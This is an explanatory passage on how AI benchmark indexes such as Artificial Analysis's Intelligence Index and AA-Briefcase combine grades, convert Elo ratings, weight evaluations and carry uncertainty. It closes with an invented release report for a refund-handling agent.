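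The order in which the evaluator combines the judges' verdicts can change the score considerably. Suppose a flawless memo faces 20 criteria, and each judge wrongly fails 2% of them at random. Each judge passes the memo on all 20 only 67% of the time, so the memo scores 67% on average. If the evaluator first took the majority verdict on each criterion and then required all 20 to pass, the memo would pass about 98% of the time, because two judges seldom make the same random mistake. Majority voting wouldn't help with mistakes that the judges share.

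A model can make up for hallucination in the Intelligence Index by scoring higher elsewhere. The non-hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience counts for 5% of the total, so a model whose hallucination rate rises from 10% to 50% loses two index points, which it can regain by writing somewhat better business reports.

### Three kinds of check, one rating

Those reports come from AA-Briefcase, which combines grades within a benchmark. Its 91 tasks belong to four simulated business projects, each lasting several weeks, and an agent may have to dig through hundreds of emails, chat messages and spreadsheets to produce a board presentation or a financial model. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes three kinds of check:

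- A rubric of pass/fail criteria covers whether the agent followed the instructions, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions.
- A comparison of analytical quality asks which of two agents' deliverables is more thorough and better supported.
- A comparison of presentation asks which looks more professional.

The two comparisons produce Elo ratings directly. To put the rubric results in the same unit, Artificial Analysis turns them into synthetic head-to-head matches. It pairs two agents' submissions for the same task and picks the winner by a fixed rule, presumably choosing the submission that met more criteria. It then fits ratings to these matches as if a judge had decided them, and combines all three kinds of results into one Elo rating.

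The conversion is clever, but the resulting ratings don't show how good the work was. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rating at the launch in June 2026, yet it met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

It also discards the size of each win, if the winner is whichever submission met more criteria. Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks with 20 criteria each. On eight tasks, agent A meets 11 criteria and agent B meets 10. On the other two, A meets 4 and B meets 18. B has met 58% of the criteria and A 48%, but A has won eight of the ten matches, which puts it 241 Elo points ahead on this part of the rating.

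Artificial Analysis says that mixing rubrics with comparisons exposes work that looks polished but is wrong. The three separate results, which the launch article discusses individually, can show this, but the combined rating can hide it, because an agent with accurate but ugly reports can tie with one whose reports are attractive but wrong. The agents with the best presentation looked at their finished pages far more often before submitting. Fable 5 did so about 21 times per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview hardly ever did. This makes the files more pleasant to read but may do little to improve the analysis.

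### The exchange rate between Elo points and solved tasks

An Elo rating has no natural maximum, so it can't go straight into an average with pass rates. Artificial Analysis rescales it:

AA-Briefcase score = (Elo − 500) / 2000, cut off at 0 and 1

The anchor, GPT-5.5 at medium effort, has a rating of 1000, so it scores 25%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 66% with a rating of 1812, the highest in October. A model would need a rating of 2500 to score 100%. By the Elo formula, it would then beat the anchor about 5,600 times for every loss.

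The company freezes each model's rating for this purpose when it adds the model to the index. Otherwise a model's index score could change whenever a new competitor arrived and the company refitted the ratings. But any error in the frozen rating stays in the index, and models added months apart may have ratings from slightly different fits.

The formula and the weights together set an exchange rate. An extra 100 Elo points adds 100/2000, or 5 percentage points, to the AA-Briefcase score. At a weight of 15%, that is 0.75 index points. Solving five more of Terminal-Bench 4.0's 66 tasks is worth 5/66 × 10, or 0.76 points. Here is what it takes on other evaluations to gain about the same amount:

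| Evaluation | Improvement worth about 0.75 index points |
|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 100 Elo points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5 of 66 tasks |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 3.5 of 70 tasks |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 3 of 40 problems |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 5 percentage points |
| HLE-Diamond | 75 of 1,000 questions |
| GDP.pdf | 15 of 100 tasks |
| AutomationBench-AA | 15 percentage points |

So three physics problems count as much as 15 document questions. The best model on GDP.pdf passed 33% of the tasks in October, so a gain of 15 there would be very large.

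Nothing about the agents determines the 2000 in the formula, yet it can decide which of them ranks higher. Suppose two agents have the same results on seven evaluations. Agent A has an AA-Briefcase rating of 1700 and solves 33 of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks. Agent B has a rating of 1500 and solves 42. The two evaluations together then contribute these index points:

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
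| Divide by 2000, weights of 15% and 10% | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| Divide by 2500, weights of 15% and 10% | 12.2 | 12.4 |
| Divide by 2000, weights of 12.5% each | 13.8 | 14.2 |

A wins under the index's own rule, but B wins if the range is a little wider or if the two evaluations have equal weights. Changing the 500 would not change the order, since it shifts both agents' scores by the same amount unless one reaches the cutoff. Artificial Analysis says it may update the parameters as models improve, which is reasonable, but a wider range would also reduce AA-Briefcase's influence on the index.

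The exchange rate between Elo points and percentage points varies widely across Artificial Analysis's indexes for particular professions, which weight capabilities by how often they come up in a field's work. AutomationBench-AA counts for 35% of the Strategy & Ops Index but only 5% of the Legal Index, while AA-Briefcase counts for 30% and 25%. If both indexes rescale Elo in the same way, 100 Elo points on AA-Briefcase are worth 4.3 percentage points on AutomationBench-AA in the Strategy & Ops Index and 25 in the Legal Index, compared with 15 in the general index. Weighting by frequency is sensible, though frequency isn't the same as importance. For example, invented citations may be rare and still be the main reason not to use a model.

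### Changing the evaluations

The choice of tasks can matter as much as their weights. The best open-weight model (one whose developer lets anyone download it) was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. In version 5 that model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, though its developer had not yet made it available for download. Opus 5.5 beat it by 31 percentage points on HLE-Diamond, 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science and 16 on the physics problems. After weighting, those three leads account for about 8.5 of the 12 points. Version 5 also dropped GDPval-AA, where Kimi K3.1 Pro was nearly level with Opus 5.5 in late November.

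The new selection may well be better, because GDPval-AA's tasks are public, whereas 60% of version 5 uses private test sets or withheld answers. But the 12-point gap was only 3 points under a slightly different choice of tests.

Removing easy tasks also widens the gaps between models. The physics evaluation has 70 problems, but the index leaves out 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, Opus 5.5 scored 61% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45%. If both would have solved the other 30, they would score 78% and 69% on the full set, a gap of 9 points instead of 16. The hard subset separates good models better, but it affects the index the same way as giving the full set 1.75 times the weight.

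Index scores from different versions can't be compared, just as Elo ratings from different arenas can't. The best score was 60 in June, when Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1, then 63 in August and 58 in October. The score fell because the evaluations had changed, not because the models had got worse. Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed GPQA Diamond, which the best models had nearly solved, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, then replaced several more evaluations in version 5. The company now has a separate Progress Index for tracking models over time.

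### Fitting one ability to many benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* also aims to compare models over time, and it avoids setting weights by hand. It treats each model as having a single hidden ability and infers that ability from the model's scores on many benchmarks. In the usual form of such a model,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with ability. A computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that best reproduce all the known scores. This is essentially the Elo formula with a benchmark in place of the opponent.

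Suppose a benchmark has b = 2 and a = 1. Models with abilities of 2, 3 and 4 should score 50%, 73% and 88%, respectively. The two steps in ability are equal, but the first adds 23 points and the second only 15, because fewer difficult tasks are left to solve. A weighted average would count the second step as the smaller improvement.

The method also doesn't require a model to attempt every benchmark, because a few scores are enough for a rough estimate of θ. Old models can therefore stay on the scale after evaluators retire the tests those models took.

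The drawback is that this method assumes each model has a single ability, θ. Kimi K3.1 Pro led every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in October but was far behind on HLE-Diamond. Under a single θ, at least part of this difference counts as noise, yet someone choosing an agent for command-line work would consider it the most useful fact in the table. The method also doesn't solve the problem with Elo, because a rating must still be converted to a score between 0 and 1 before it fits the formula.

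The gaps between models on such a scale are also less reliable than their order, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that the gaps are meaningful. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) fitted a similar scale to estimate how fast AI prices fall when quality is held constant. Its main estimate was 0.73 log points a year, or roughly a halving of prices. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination hardly changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. But it changed the gaps between models, which moved the price estimate by 0.49 log points, two thirds of its original size.

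### Time horizons and the Remote Labor Index

METR's time horizon replaces the abstract unit with hours of human work. An evaluator reduces every result to a pass or a fail, estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, and fits a curve such as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. With h = 2 hours and β = 1, an agent should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

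"Two hours of work" is easier to understand than "58 points", and a new set of tasks can extend the same scale. But the method needs a pass or fail result for every task. RE-Bench's continuous scores must first be converted to pass or fail using a threshold, and the comparisons in AA-Briefcase can't be used at all.

The curve also makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for the agent. The Center for AI Safety checked this on the Remote Labor Index and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as tasks took humans longer. Agents still fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a professional, but they can finish some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours.

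The horizon, the project length at which a model succeeds half the time, is meaningless when success barely changes with length. Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8% of the projects, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours. If success fell slightly with length (β = 0.1), the formula would put Fable 5's horizon at about two thousandths of a second. If success rose just as slightly (β = −0.1), the horizon would be 24,000 years. The Center wisely decided to keep reporting the pass rate.

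### Separate columns and cost

An evaluator can also report the grades separately. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the Princeton project behind the corrected τ-bench results, keeps a separate table for each benchmark and shows accuracy next to the cost of the run. Readers can then rule out any agent that another *dominates*, meaning the other is at least as good in every column and better in at least one.

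Artificial Analysis publishes enough to do this with the index. At their highest settings, these models cost the following amounts per task:

| Model | Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 |

None of the three dominates another, since each higher score costs more. Claude Fable 5.1, at $13.04, is excluded because Opus 5.5 scores higher and costs less. Opus 5.5 scores three index points higher than Sol at about eight times the price. The effort setting matters as much as the model, since Opus 5.5 at low effort costs $0.98 per task but scores 35.

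The approach becomes less decisive with each added column. In October, Opus 5.5 led three of the nine evaluations and five other models led the rest, so none of these six models dominates another. The reader has to decide which evaluations matter most. That makes the results harder to summarize in a headline, but the weighted average involves the same decision and makes it harder to see, because it is built into the weights.

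A few subtotals are a reasonable compromise. Raschka, who has an online gallery of language model designs, shows the index's total alongside separate scores for knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge.

### Carrying uncertainty through to the total

Each evaluation has its own margin of error, and the total inherits all of them. If the errors are independent,

standard error of the index = √(sum of (weight × standard error)²)

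The table applies this to Opus 5.5 for the evaluations that matter most, assuming one attempt per task, pass/fail grading on FrontierCode, and a plausible score of 60% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

| Evaluation | Tasks | Standard error (percentage points) | Effect on the index (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 5.9 | 0.88 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 40 | 7.7 | 0.77 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 4.3 | 0.65 |
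| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

With rough values for the other four, the standard error of the index is about 1.5 points. Artificial Analysis runs most of the small evaluations three or five times, which might reduce it to about 1.1. More than half of the remaining variance comes from 110 science and physics tasks. Adding 20 physics problems would improve the precision of the index more than adding 1,000 questions to HLE-Diamond.

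All the models attempt the same tasks, so the difference between two models' scores also has a standard error of perhaps 1.1 points. Opus 5.5's one-point lead over Astra is therefore no evidence that it is better. Its three-point lead over Sol probably is evidence, if we consider only the error from the choice of tasks.

Errors by the judges are harder to deal with because they aren't independent. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, which together make up 30% of the index. If it scored some model two percentage points too high on all three, that model would gain 0.6 index points. The risk is lower where Luna only compares an answer with a key. Still, scores rose slightly when Artificial Analysis upgraded its grader models in August, although the rankings stayed largely the same.

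The formula can't easily handle a refitted Elo scale or a cutoff, so simulation is the better method for an index like this. The evaluator draws a new set of tasks at random from the existing ones, with replacement, and keeps all attempts at a task together. They also draw plausible error rates for each judge from an audit, refit the Elo ratings and recalculate the index. After a thousand repetitions, they can report the range of each model's score and how often each model came first. Repeating this with other reasonable weights would show which conclusions depend on the weighting.

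### A report for one agent

Many evaluators need to decide whether to release one agent and don't need to rank dozens of models. An invented example is a support agent that handles refunds, tested once on each of 200 tasks before it replaces an earlier version.

| | What is measured | Grader | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gates** | Refund issued without an identity check | Program reading the tool calls | 2 of 200 (1%) | 0.1–3.6% |
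| | Correct final database | Program | 164 of 200 (82%) | 77–87% |
| | Correct in all four attempts | Program, on 50 repeated tasks | 33 of 50 (66%) | 53–79% |
| | Reply explains the decision correctly | Judge, corrected by an audit | 78% | 70–86% |
| **Score** | Share of objectives met | Program | 91% | 88–94% |
| **Comparison** | Reply preferred to the earlier version's | Judge panel, both orders | 56.5% (+45 Elo) | 51–62% |
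| **Cost** | Model use per task | Billing records | $0.42 | – |
| **Judge error** | Accepted replies that were wrong | People, rereading 60 of 170 | 6 of 60 | |
| | Rejected replies that were right | People, rereading all 30 | 3 of 30 | |

The identity check comes first because no other result can make up for a failure on it. With two violations in 200 tasks, the true rate could still be above 3%, which would mean more than 300 violations a month for a company that handles 10,000 refunds in that time. The company should read both transcripts before it looks at anything else.

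Together, the 91% and the 82% suggest that the agent meets about half of the objectives, on average, in the tasks it fails.

The judge accepted 170 of the 200 replies, or 85%. People reread a random 60 of those and found that 6 were wrong, so about 17 of the 170 probably were. They also found 3 good replies among the 30 that the judge rejected. The corrected number of good replies is 170 − 17 + 3 = 156, or 78%. The interval has to allow for the small audit as well as the choice of tasks, so it widens from about 5 points on each side to about 8. If the company had set a target of 80%, the agent would have appeared to meet it based on the judge's figure, but the corrected figure is too uncertain to show whether it did.

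The comparison shows only that the new replies are probably better than the old ones. The judges saw each pair in both orders and recorded a tie when their verdict changed with the order, which left 88 wins, 62 losses and 50 ties. The 45-point gain should be reported alongside the 78%, not in place of it.

The table has no total. If a manager wants one for a dashboard, the company can calculate it from the score, comparison and cost for any version that has passed the gates, and print the weights beside it.
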